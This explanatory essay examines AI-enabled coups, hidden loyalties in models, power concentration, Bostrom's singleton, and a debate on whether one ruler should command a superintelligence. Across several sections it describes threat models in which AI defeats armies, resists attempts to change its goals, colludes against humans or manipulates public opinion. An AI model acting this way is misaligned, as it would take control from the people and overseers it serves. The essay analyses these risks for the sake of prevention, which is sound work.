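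The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A few people with sole use of a large AI workforce could plan and carry out a project of that size without persuading anyone else that it was a good idea. They might develop weapons, or hack and disable the army's systems. Parliament, the courts and rival companies could still object, but they would have no experts of similar ability to help them understand or stop the plan.

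A plotter would also need AI he could trust. If he suspected it had aims of its own, he might expect it to turn on him after the coup. Unsolved problems in controlling AI therefore give some protection against human plotters, although they create the danger that the AI takes power for itself.

### Who would enforce the safeguards

Davidson and his co-authors propose rules for companies and governments, and 80,000 Hours adds several more. The main ones address different risks:

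| Risk | Main safeguards | Who would have to enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Train government and military AI to obey the law; publish rules for its use | Legislatures, courts and the armed forces |
| Hidden loyalty | Audit models and their training; prevent secret tampering; protect whistleblowers | AI companies, outside auditors and regulators |
| Exclusive access | Share strong systems with several trusted bodies; buy critical systems from several suppliers | AI companies and the government |

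In each case, the people who enforce the safeguard may include those it is meant to restrain. A president appoints many of the officials who would apply the rules to his own AI, and a company's directors decide what its auditors can see. Hobbes thought that a chain of supervisors had to end with someone nobody supervised, but separate bodies can supervise one another. For example, a legislature could pay for its own auditors, and a court could order a company to give them access.

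Buying military AI from several suppliers can lower or raise the risk of a coup, depending on how many suppliers' systems a plotter needs to control. Suppose a government uses three suppliers, and each independently has a 10% chance of supplying systems with a hidden loyalty to the plotter. If he needs at least two suppliers' systems, the chance that he has enough is 2.8%, compared with 10% when there is only one supplier. If he needs only one of the three, the chance is 27%. Forces that use different suppliers therefore have to be able to stop one another, so that no single supplier's systems are enough to take the capital.

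Sharing access could also give more people AI that can design pathogens. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends sharing the best systems widely when this is safe, and only with bodies such as Congress and independent auditors when it is not.

Talking about the danger of an AI-enabled coup could make one more likely. If every faction expects the others to use AI to seize power, each has a reason to move first, as in Hobbes's state of nature. 80,000 Hours recommends less accusatory language for this reason, and prefers work on audits and transparency to detailed descriptions of how a coup might go.

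### Losing control without a coup

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes coups as one of several ways power could become concentrated. Another is a technological or economic lead that lets one country or company pull away from the rest. Such a lead could weaken democratic institutions without anyone breaking the law.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described how this might happen. She expects citizens of a country like the United States to keep the vote, but in her scenario small groups inside the parties would choose candidates with the help of AI systems from large technology companies, and those systems would favour candidates who approved of the companies. Most people would have no job and depend on the state, so the candidate who promised the best handouts would win. Voters might be content because they would be getting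 richer. Meanwhile, a small group would decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believed.

80,000 Hours gives a similar story, in which an invented company called Apex gains power without having to seize it. Fear of China leads the US government to put all American AI development under one council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the AI advisers the whole council relies on. When the president wants to block a merger that would give Apex 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's models predict economic collapse, and he drops the idea. Citizens who ask their own AI assistants about the merger are told that it serves the national interest.

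In both stories, voters can remove the people in office but not the people who make the decisions. If no other institution can hold the decision-makers to account, the country is a dictatorship by the definition used here, even though it still holds elections.

Almost everyone would lose from this, including most people who are powerful today, so they would have reason to band together to prevent it. But Hadshar argues that they might not see it in time. If events move too fast for anyone to follow without AI, journalists and judges will depend on AI too, and its biases could affect all of them at once. People could also lose the means to resist, since a strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the workers.

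Hadshar doesn't think this outcome is certain. Many people have a little power now, and AI that helped them coordinate could make the majority stronger than ever. Competition between companies might also keep good models cheap and widely available. 80,000 Hours adds that existing laws and regulators may be adequate, and that AI research might never speed up enough to give one developer a lasting lead. The gradual route also takes longer than a coup, so voters would have more elections in which to reverse it, provided they noticed while their votes still counted.

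### AI that refuses to help

If AI does the work that soldiers and officials used to do, perhaps it could also refuse as they could. Anthropic took this approach in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its model Claude to think and behave. Anthropic writes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to regard itself as one of these "many hands". It wants Claude to refuse to help with such a seizure, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself.

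Claude is supposed to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly. Helping someone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude should never do, whatever the argument for it. But it should refuse only as a conscientious objector would, without lying, sabotaging the work or resisting being shut down, because Anthropic also wants humans to be able to correct an AI whose judgement is wrong.

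Soldiers have different families, friends and beliefs, so some may refuse to help seize power even if most obey, whereas copies of one AI model share the same training and will tend to make the same choice. If that training successfully taught them to refuse, a plotter could lose his whole workforce at once. If it failed, or if he found a way around it, every copy might obey.

A plotter could also look for a different model. If five capable models each had an independent 80% chance of refusing reliably, the chance that all five would refuse is about 33%, and the plotter needs only one that complies. He might also retrain an open-weight model until it stopped refusing, or divide the plot into tasks that each looked harmless. Refusal therefore protects people best when all the strongest models refuse and nobody can easily remove that behaviour. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access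 models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of who may limit a government's use of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected any such restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets it exclude a supplier from defence work.

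Courts have ruled differently on two versions of the designation, which rest on different laws. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

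The dispute was about limits that Anthropic wanted to place on a customer, not about a model refusing orders during a coup, but it shows how a government might react to such refusals. The two uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out would also help anyone planning to rule without consent, since autonomous weapons can replace soldiers and mass surveillance can find opponents. That doesn't show that the Pentagon had any such plan, because a government might reject the limits simply to keep a contractor from deciding which lawful operations it could carry out.

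The main argument against relying on AI to refuse to help seize power is that its developer shapes what it refuses. Anthropic, for example, writes Claude's constitution, trains Claude to follow it and can change both. If an army ran on Claude, Anthropic's view of what was legitimate could determine whether the army fought, although no voter had chosen the company's directors. In a crisis, a mistaken refusal could leave soldiers undefended. A dishonest director could also give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to refuse everyone except himself.

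Anthropic's defenders can reply that it stated its limits openly and that the Pentagon could buy from another company. This is a good answer as long as there are other suppliers and the company is much weaker than the state. In June, the government was able to shut off Anthropic's newest models with a single order. The answer would be much less convincing if one company supplied most of the army's AI, or if its limits were secret.

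Hadshar gives an example of secrecy that might seem justified. A well-meaning company could build in a hidden way to switch off its models if a government used them to seize power. Audits for hidden loyalties, which prevent a coup by the company, would also find and remove this check on the government. Similarly, closer government control of AI companies makes a takeover harder for a company but easier for officials.

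It would be better for a legislature to decide which orders military AI must refuse than to leave that decision to the executive or the AI company. Several independent bodies could test whether the AI refuses those orders, and courts could settle disputes. The limits would then have democratic backing, and no company could quietly change them. But this relies on the legislature and courts remaining independent of the executive, so it has to be in place before someone tries to seize power.

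### Several powers, each with one ruler

Suppose three nuclear powers are each safe from the other two. Their balance doesn't stop a president in one of them from replacing the army with machines that obey only him. His nuclear weapons would even protect him from foreigners who wanted to help his subjects, much as impregnable defences protect the torturers in Yudkowsky's hell polis. If the same thing happened in all three countries, the world would still be multipolar, but everyone in them would live under a dictator. (How such rulers would behave once they felt secure is a question for the 2026 debate.)

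Foreign rivals have sometimes helped to end dictatorships. Hadshar points out that other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union had to compete with countries that were visibly more successful. But she worries that future rulers might divide the world's resources among themselves and use AI to enforce the agreement permanently. Each ruler could then rely on the others to keep the agreement, and their subjects would lose any help the rivalry had given them.

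Rivalry between states can also help a single ruler to emerge. Fear of a foreign competitor gives a government a reason to bring its best AI under one command and to deploy it in the army before anyone has tested it properly. Whoever then seized that command would also gain the country's lead over its rivals. As 80,000 Hours acknowledges, even the most powerful government doesn't make all the world's important decisions, so a coup in one country might leave its leader far from ruling the world. But if that country was already close to outgrowing or disarming the others, its new leader would be close to ruling them too.

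## Bostrom's singleton: is one highest authority a dictatorship?

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Nick Bostrom calls any world order with a single highest decision-maker a singleton. The decision-maker can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. It could be a dictator who had taken over every country and had no foreign enemies left to bring him down, but it could also be an elected parliament or a machine that hardly ever used its authority.

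A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Some of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check on each other, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everyone may obey the code with nobody in charge. However, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

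The term "singleton" is broad, so a good argument for having one does not by itself show that we need a ruler. A republic or a shared code might serve the same purpose.

### What one highest authority could prevent

According to Bostrom, any singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. One example is an arms race, which is expensive even if no war follows. He also fears a race to colonise space that would use up much of what the settlers were competing for. A singleton set up in advance might stop a small group from using superintelligence to take nearly everything, although such a group might also become the singleton.

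Another of Bostrom's reasons for a singleton is that it could influence how societies evolve. Suppose two space colonies start out equal. One puts its whole surplus into expansion and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends some of its surplus on music and long holidays and grows by 2%. After 500 years the first is about 130 times as large as the second, so almost everything belongs to the colony that went without music and long holidays, even though neither attacked the other. A singleton could change this by taxing expansion.

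The writer Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *Meditations on Moloch*, where he calls for "a Gardener over the entire universe" to protect human values from competition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that Alexander also saw the risk in central control ("you risk Stalin"), though without it people stay stuck in races that nobody wants. Carlsmith thinks the case for a Gardener depends on questions of fact, such as how much of a handicap goodness is and how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate on their own.

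In the example, the slower colony has grown about 20,000-fold in those 500 years, so only its share of the total has shrunk. Its people may not mind if they can defend what they have, but if their neighbour can take everything, they will need a singleton or somebody else to protect them.

Bostrom thinks that life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human groups have grown from bands of hunters to nations and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence because the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, mostly by admitting newly independent states.

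### The urn of inventions

Bostrom gave a more urgent reason for strong central authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We haven't drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck, and we can't put a ball back.

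Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and others would have worked it out anyway. Governments could have tried to confiscate all the glass, but probably only after losing several cities.

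The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

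- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their security is at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that destructive few. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city, 80 cities would still be destroyed if police stopped 99% of them, and eight if police stopped 99.9%. Even if making people kinder halved the number of would-be destroyers, he suggests, the risk might fall by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how few of them it would take to cause a catastrophe with a new weapon.

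He therefore sees only two general remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to catch almost anyone preparing such an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI flags suspicious behaviour for officers to check. If this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. The other remedy is global governance strong enough to stop states from using a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Some dangers would require both, since a single state that refused to watch its citizens could endanger everybody.

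If the hypothesis is true, it strongly supports the claim that everyone is unsafe when many actors have great power. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doesn't say whether the benefits of the remedies would outweigh their drawbacks.

The remedies also don't require a ruler over everything. States could do their own policing, and a group of them could enforce a ban on a few weapons against any one member. Bostrom limits his case to acts that a very large majority condemns and to disputes that could devastate civilisation. But he adds that one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would also be enough to address this danger.

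### A bad regime that lasts

Bostrom gives the main argument against his own remedies. People might have only days between learning of a black ball and needing protection from it, so they would have to build the surveillance system beforehand and keep it on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever gained control of the system could use it at once. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, because the regime could forbid the experiments that would show a better way.

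When one country among many goes wrong, its people can emigrate, neighbours can invade, and competitors can overtake it or set a better example. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom notes that none of this would help against a bad singleton. He also thinks surveillance and mind control might make a singleton stable for ever, which would protect people if it were good but trap them if it were bad.

John Locke had made a similar objection to absolute monarchy in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He wrote that people who leave the state of nature by submitting to an absolute ruler take care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. Locke argued that a subject wronged by such a ruler has no judge to appeal to, so the ruler is still in the state of nature with his subjects, but now has an army. He thought it much worse to be at the mercy of one man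 who commands 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate men.

Whether Locke is right about safety depends on how much harm one person can do. In his day, an ordinary criminal could kill a few people, while a king could ruin a country. If Bostrom's black ball exists, any of the 100,000 separate men could destroy a city, and facing them all might be worse than facing one commander. Locke's objection that there is no judge to appeal to against an absolute ruler would still apply.

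Immanuel Kant feared one power "overgrowing the rest" and turning into a universal monarchy. He preferred separate states, despite the danger of war. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* quotes his argument from *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that "a soulless despotism" finally decays into anarchy. Scholars disagree about what he was rejecting. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), reads him as opposing only a world state created by force. On that reading, he could accept one that free peoples chose to join.

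Modern technology weakens Kant's argument about size, because a central government can now monitor and reach distant provinces quickly. But if despots lose control when their territory is too large to govern, better surveillance would also remove one way despotisms used to end.

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects even to a ruler who never does any harm. A slave with a kind master may go for years without receiving an order, but the master could start giving orders whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination and thinks it makes the slave unfree. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes his comparison with open doors, in which freedom requires both that the doors are open and that there is "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no difficulty or penalty. Yudkowsky's Sysop would be a doorkeeper of this kind, even if most people never noticed it.

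One difficulty with Pettit's standard is that enough of your neighbours could always overpower you if they joined forces, so if the mere possibility counts, nobody has ever been free. A defender can answer that unorganised neighbours are not yet an agent with a will, whereas a guarantor already is. People who define freedom as the absence of interference would say that the slave of a reliably kind master is free, though perhaps not secure. In their view everything depends on how reliable the master is, but Pettit thinks reliability is never enough unless the people the master rules share control over him.

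### Whether superintelligence leads there anyway

The 2026 essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that superintelligence (ASI) would by default produce a global dictatorship in practice, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state built the ASI. Suppose DARPA, the American military research agency, builds one, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the AI defeats the army. If Congress orders DARPA to hand over the AI, DARPA can refuse. Democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the AI allowed it to.

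A reader of the essay replied that dozens of companies and governments are competing, so no single one may get that far ahead. The reader added that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not turn it into stable government, and that people inside DARPA might leak or sabotage the plan. The points about these wars and leaks are much weaker if machines can replace the ruler's human helpers, as in an AI-assisted coup. The reader also thought that an AI dependent on its host country for electricity and staff could not overwhelm that country, which is true as long as it depends on them.

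The essay is right that if one party could defeat everyone else, democracy would exist only with that party's permission. By Pettit's standard, that is already domination. Whether it is also a dictatorship depends on who gives the permission. In the DARPA example, one man does, because the AI obeys only him. If the AI obeyed only orders that the president, Congress and the courts had all approved, none of them could use it to rule alone.

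### Six tests

These arguments suggest six questions to ask about any highest authority. Kant feared conquest, so the first is who chose the authority. Locke's missing judge raises the next two, which are what limits the authority and who can enforce those limits. Pettit would ask whether people can contest its decisions. The definition of dictatorship used here adds whether they can remove it, and Bostrom's list of lost escape routes adds whether they can leave.

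The table applies these tests to four cases: a democratic world republic, an AI that guarantees only security, a treaty regime in which states jointly enforce a few rules, and one human ruler with an obedient AI.

| Test | World republic | Minimal AI guarantor | Treaty regime | Single human ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | Voters | Its builders, unless they asked others first | Governments, some of them unelected | Usually himself and a few helpers |
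| What limits it? | A constitution and local governments | Its own goals | The treaty's subject matter | His own wishes |
| Who can enforce the limits? | Courts, legislators, provinces | Nobody, once it is dominant | The other members | Nobody |
| Can people contest decisions? | Yes, in court and at elections | Only if it listens to appeals | States can, and citizens through them | Only by asking him |
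| Can anyone remove it? | Officials, yes | Only if it agrees to shut down | Members can amend it together | No |
| Can people leave? | They can move between provinces | Not beyond its reach | They can move between countries | No |

No singleton fully passes the last test, because a singleton leaves people nowhere independent to escape to. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep many different societies within it, so that people could at least move from one to another.

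The first test doesn't decide whether an authority is a dictatorship either. Voters can elect a president who then abolishes elections, and most citizens of today's democracies never voted for their constitution. The definition depends on whether the ruled can hold the rulers to account and remove them. The single human ruler is clearly a dictator, unlike the government of a working world republic.

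A world republic could stop working, though, because its elections would mean little if the winners controlled what everyone read, or if AIs could vote. If an AI and all its copies each made one copy a day, they would outnumber living humans in just over a month. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, mention that AI voters could break democracy because they are so easy to copy, but think that markets and democratic government can be adapted even to a civilisation spread over many planets. They imagine layers of federation in which the widest layer makes the fewest demands. That would answer part of Kant's worry about size, since the most distant government would have the least to enforce.

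Goldstein and Salib compare today's predictions of permanent domination with those of Karl Marx, who expected capital and power to concentrate in ever fewer hands. Liberal countries responded by building welfare states and breaking up monopolies such as Standard Oil. The comparison is encouraging, but people won those reforms while states still needed their citizens, and AI could end that need.

A treaty regime is not a dictatorship, although some of its members may be. Members strong enough to leave or resist the rest might do so, and the regime would then stop being a singleton. It might also grow beyond its original purpose. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes how this could happen to a superintelligence with a limited role in government. Legislatures might keep giving it new tasks because it does the old ones so well, it might exceed its powers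 in a crisis and be forgiven afterwards, or it might find that every problem is connected to the ones it is allowed to handle.

Formal limits on such growth can be weak. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a proposed law should be left to member states. In 2012, twelve of them objected to a proposed law on the right to strike. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because it lacked support among governments. The rules would have allowed the Commission to go ahead despite the parliaments' objections.

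The AI guarantor is the difficult case because the answer depends on whether anyone can change its goals. If nobody can, it is not strictly a dictatorship, because no person or small group rules, unless the AI itself counts as a person. But everyone, including its makers, is at its mercy. If its makers can still change its goals, they can use it to rule, and the world has a dictatorship of programmers, even if they have not yet given any orders. Making the AI easier to correct therefore doesn't solve the problem unless many people share control over the corrections.

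People might also be unable to judge how well a superintelligence was doing its job. Rost notes that legislators can hold a central bank to account because their own economists can help them see whether it has met its inflation target. If a superintelligence claimed to have prevented three wars by adjusting grain prices, perhaps nobody else could check. Better tools could help if its reasoning were only hidden, but not if no human could follow it. In any case, knowing more than everyone else would not give the AI a right to rule them, just as a doctor's skill gives her no right to force treatment on her patients.

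### How to bind an actor that nobody can resist

A dominant actor can be held to limits if it has parts that can check one another. Without such parts, the limits would be only promises, because an actor that outsiders could restrain would not be dominant. In a well-run country, no gang or town can resist the whole state, but nobody within the state is dominant, because a court can overrule a minister and a legislature can dismiss him.

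The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power*, traces this idea from classical antiquity to the founding of the United States. In his account, security requires avoiding the extremes of anarchy and hierarchy. The area in which people have to avoid both has grown with technology, and since the invention of nuclear weapons it has covered the whole world. Under this theory, security therefore now requires a world government whose parts restrain each other. On this view, the three-step argument goes wrong in its last step because it replaces anarchy with hierarchy, which can also endanger people.

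Dividing power inside a government again raises the question of whether divided power is stable. If a court and a legislature can keep each other in check indefinitely, perhaps states could do the same without a world government. But a state can fight a war by itself, while a good constitution gives each body powers that are of little use alone. A legislature can vote money for an army but doesn't command it, and a general commands the army but can't pay it for long. This works only while nobody can take over the other bodies' powers by force, as generals have often done.

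Suppose five bodies share control of a guarantor, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The number of approvals needed for any action determines what the corrupt ones can do:

| Approvals needed | Chance that corrupt bodies can order an abuse | Chance that they can block a necessary action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
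| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If a single controller has a 10% chance of being corrupt, requiring approval from three or four of five bodies makes abuse far less likely. But if all five rely on the same AI for advice, and it has a 10% chance of misleading them, they may all go wrong together, which brings the risk back to about 10%. Rost expects this problem with any AI far more capable than its overseers. Normally, a secretive official may still have to answer to parliament, which can dismiss an official who gives bad answers. With a superintelligence, all these checks depend on someone being able to understand what it is doing, so they would tend to fail at the same time.

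Several superintelligences could watch each other instead. Rost thinks this could remove the single point of failure, but his analysis covers only one AI. The AIs would need different designs and a reason not to join forces against the humans they were supposed to protect.

Designers could also build the limits into the guarantor. According to Rost, nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence accept correction from people it could easily defeat. It might value being corrected, but giving it that value is the unsolved problem of alignment. Its hardware might make escape impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable mind. If it were too weak to escape, it would not be the superintelligence the plan called for. Rost leaves open the possibility that it might choose to accept limits to keep people's trust.

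*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* considers an AI that would protect democracy against everyone, including its makers. Such an AI would have to refuse some attempts to change it, so its makers could not repair a mistake in its goals. The AI might also prevent people from replacing democracy with something better. The essay suggests laws that would open the training process to public inspection while the makers are still weak enough for the law to restrain them.

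A compromise would allow changes to the AI only if many independent bodies approved. Bostrom proposes something similar for surveillance, a system that runs only with the permission of several independent parties and shows each official only what he needs to see. Cryptography could enforce this against human officials, but it would do less against an AI that could persuade all the parties to agree. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the democracy essay thought a superintelligence could steer public opinion to any result it wanted without breaking the law, so elections and approvals would continue without limiting its power.

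In an emergency, the Romans appointed a dictator, who had full authority for at most six months and a duty to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost explains that the system worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he hadn't. Four centuries later, Julius Caesar became dictator for life after defeating every army that could have stopped him.

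A guarantor with a fixed term would have less time to go wrong. If the risk were 0.1% a year, its chance of going wrong within 50 years would be about 5%. But the dangers it had been holding back would return when its term ended, unless people had used the time to build better defences. If they weren't ready, even an honest guarantor would have a reason to stay on, and a dishonest one would always claim that they weren't ready. It would be safer for its authority to lapse automatically unless a broad assembly renewed it. This too requires the assembly to control something the guarantor needs, such as permission for its chips to keep running.

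The most reliable limit would be enough strength in other hands, so that nobody became dominant in the first place. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* sketches a plan in which everyone gets a personal AI, and each new generation is too small an improvement to defeat all the existing AIs together. As a rough rule, suppose a developer runs a share h of the world's AI chips, and its new model is k times as capable per chip. It cannot overpower everyone else as long as

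k × h < 1 − h.

With a tenth of the chips, it could safely make its model up to nine times as capable before sharing it. With 40%, the limit is 1.5 times, and with half, even a small improvement is too much. The essay gives the plan only a 1–10% chance of working. The plan would still require an international agreement to keep progress slow and a way to shut down data centres that broke the rules, so the agreement would need much of the same enforcement as a treaty regime.

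### Whether a singleton could stay united

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that nobody needs to worry about an everlasting ruler, because no mind or state can stay united enough to be one. It claims that people and countries unite against outside resistance and divide when it is gone. A power that had conquered everything would face no outside resistance, so its departments and factions would compete for control. Even if they agreed about ultimate values, each would want more resources for its own work. A superintelligent dictator would either lose touch with these factions or take so many of their conflicts into his own mind that he became divided himself.

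The Palladium essay adds that values change as the world does. Eighteenth-century Americans had a fairly clear idea of liberty, but the society they built with it has made the idea much harder to apply. A guarantor that transformed the world would have the same trouble applying its own goals. The essay also cites results in logic, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for a design whose goals would provably remain stable and did not find one.

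The history of China gives the argument some support. Qin overreached once it had no rivals, and later dynasties kept breaking up. But somebody ruled all of China for about half of the next two thousand years, even though the officials aged, lied and had families of their own. An AI could store many exact copies of its goals and compare them to find errors. That wouldn't settle what an old goal means in a new world, but it would prevent some of the decay that affects human governments. The theorems don't show that decay is inevitable either, because a system may keep its goals even if it can't prove that it always will.

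Bostrom also writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It may contain countless people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, as long as it has a final way of settling their disputes that none of them can overthrow. Palladium's argument suggests that some faction will always be able to overthrow it eventually. Even so, a singleton that lasted only a century could kill everyone who might have replaced it.

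If Palladium is right, a single ruler could not be a permanent tyrant, but nor could it provide lasting safety. Its subjects would eventually be caught in a civil war between factions armed with a superintelligence's weapons.

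## One ruler or many holders: a 2026 debate on obedient superintelligence

If one person commanded a superintelligence that nobody could resist, everyone else's future would depend on what that person wanted. In 2026, Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, and a writer who posts as cousin_it debated whether this would be worse than spreading superintelligence widely.

They had already argued about it in comment threads. For the debate, they exchanged drafts privately, and each revised to answer the other's points. After about ten rounds over a month, neither wanted to revise further, so they published, although they still disagreed. Both would rather that nobody built superintelligence, or that it followed human morality instead of someone's orders. Herd thinks the question still matters because developers may first succeed in building AI that simply obeys, and someone will then have to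 decide how many people get it.

### Herd's case for secure power

Herd accepts that power has usually gone with cruelty, but he attributes the cruelty to the struggle for power. Past rulers had to fight their way to the top and could never stop fighting, because a deposed king might be tortured along with his family. The struggle favoured ruthless people and made them worse. Herd thinks that "secure power probably purifies", because a ruler with the only superintelligence would have no rivals to fear.

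He also thinks such a ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing. Much of the worst cruelty in history was driven by greed, and a ruler whose machines produced everything would gain nothing by robbing his subjects. If world output grew a thousandfold and the ruler kept 99% of it, the remaining 1% would still be ten times what the whole world produces today.

Many people have also died because of ignorance. In 1959 the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple its meat production within a year. Farms slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock to reach the target. Production then collapsed, and the party chief killed himself in 1960. An honest superintelligence would have warned everyone involved.

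Herd also expects the ruler to improve. Over decades or centuries, he could safely listen to his critics and ask his AI whether they were right. Herd thinks most people would eventually want others to be free and happy, while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects.

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, the longer version of his argument, Herd estimates a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one person gains lasting control. By a good outcome he means one that the people living in it, and many thoughtful people today, would approve of. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10%, mainly because the ruler might be a sadist.

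These estimates rest mostly on Herd's view of human nature. He thinks nearly everyone feels more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that malevolent people make up less than 1% of the population but a larger share of the powerful. If they were 1% of the population and five times as common among people close to controlling a superintelligence, the risk would be 5%. But nobody has measured how common they are in that group. Herd says he is very uncertain and found almost no earlier analysis of the question. His figures also assume that the AI obeys.

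### Leopold II and the famines in India

In reply, cousin_it argues that subjects have usually suffered more when their rulers had more absolute power, and compares King Leopold II's treatment of the Belgians and the Congolese. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament, but the Congo was his personal possession from 1885 to 1908, and his agents there took hostages and burned villages to make people collect rubber. Nobody had taken a census, so estimates of the death toll range from around one million to more than ten million.

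Leopold ruled both countries, so his temperament cannot explain the difference. But he had both more power and more to gain in the Congo, and Herd blames the rubber profits. The comparison cannot separate the effect of power from the effect of profit.

Another of cousin_it's examples is harder for Herd to answer. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and it drove them off their land. Herd replies that settlers wanted the land, while a ruler with whole galaxies would not miss the Earth. cousin_it still asks why such a ruler would devote any resources to existing people when he could create new beings he liked better.

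In the debate, cousin_it claims that famines in India regularly killed many millions under British rule and stopped instantly at independence. The claim is roughly right about the largest famines. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people, and India has had no famine on that scale since 1947. But a drought in Maharashtra in the early 1970s may have caused around 130,000 extra deaths, and before 1943, British India had gone about forty years without a famine as large as Bengal's.

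The economist Amartya Sen explains India's later record on famine by its elections and free press, which make it politically risky for a government to let people starve. China's history supports him. It was independent too, but its people could not vote out the government, and a famine there killed tens of millions between 1959 and 1961. Elections did much less about everyday hunger. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, led to more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused. The Indian case is therefore good evidence for accountable government, but it offers little evidence on whether everyone should own a superintelligence.

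### Flattery and comfort

Rulers tend to like people who agree with them, and cousin_it expects them to want the same from an AI. One of cousin_it's examples is the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on Claude. Herd answers that a competent superintelligence would flatter the ruler only if he told it to, and that he would remember giving the order. But Herd concedes in a footnote that people avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that a ruler might order flattery for this reason.

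In the summer of 1959, Mao Zedong similarly dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the policies behind the famine. Mao pressed on with them, and the famine grew worse. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a formal model of such regimes, in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other and better-informed subordinates cannot stop the ruler. An AI that feared nothing would remove one cause of the problem, subordinates' fear of speaking, but the ruler could still refuse to listen.

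One commenter doubted that comfort would make a ruler wiser, arguing that people often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and that a superintelligence could supply the ruler with endless distractions. They compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and never faces a difficulty he didn't choose.

A long reign would help only if the ruler kept an open mind. Suppose each year he has a 1% chance of asking his AI to help him become wiser and a 0.5% chance of ordering it to protect his present beliefs from change. If whichever he does first is permanent, there is a one-in-three chance that he locks in his beliefs, however long he lives.

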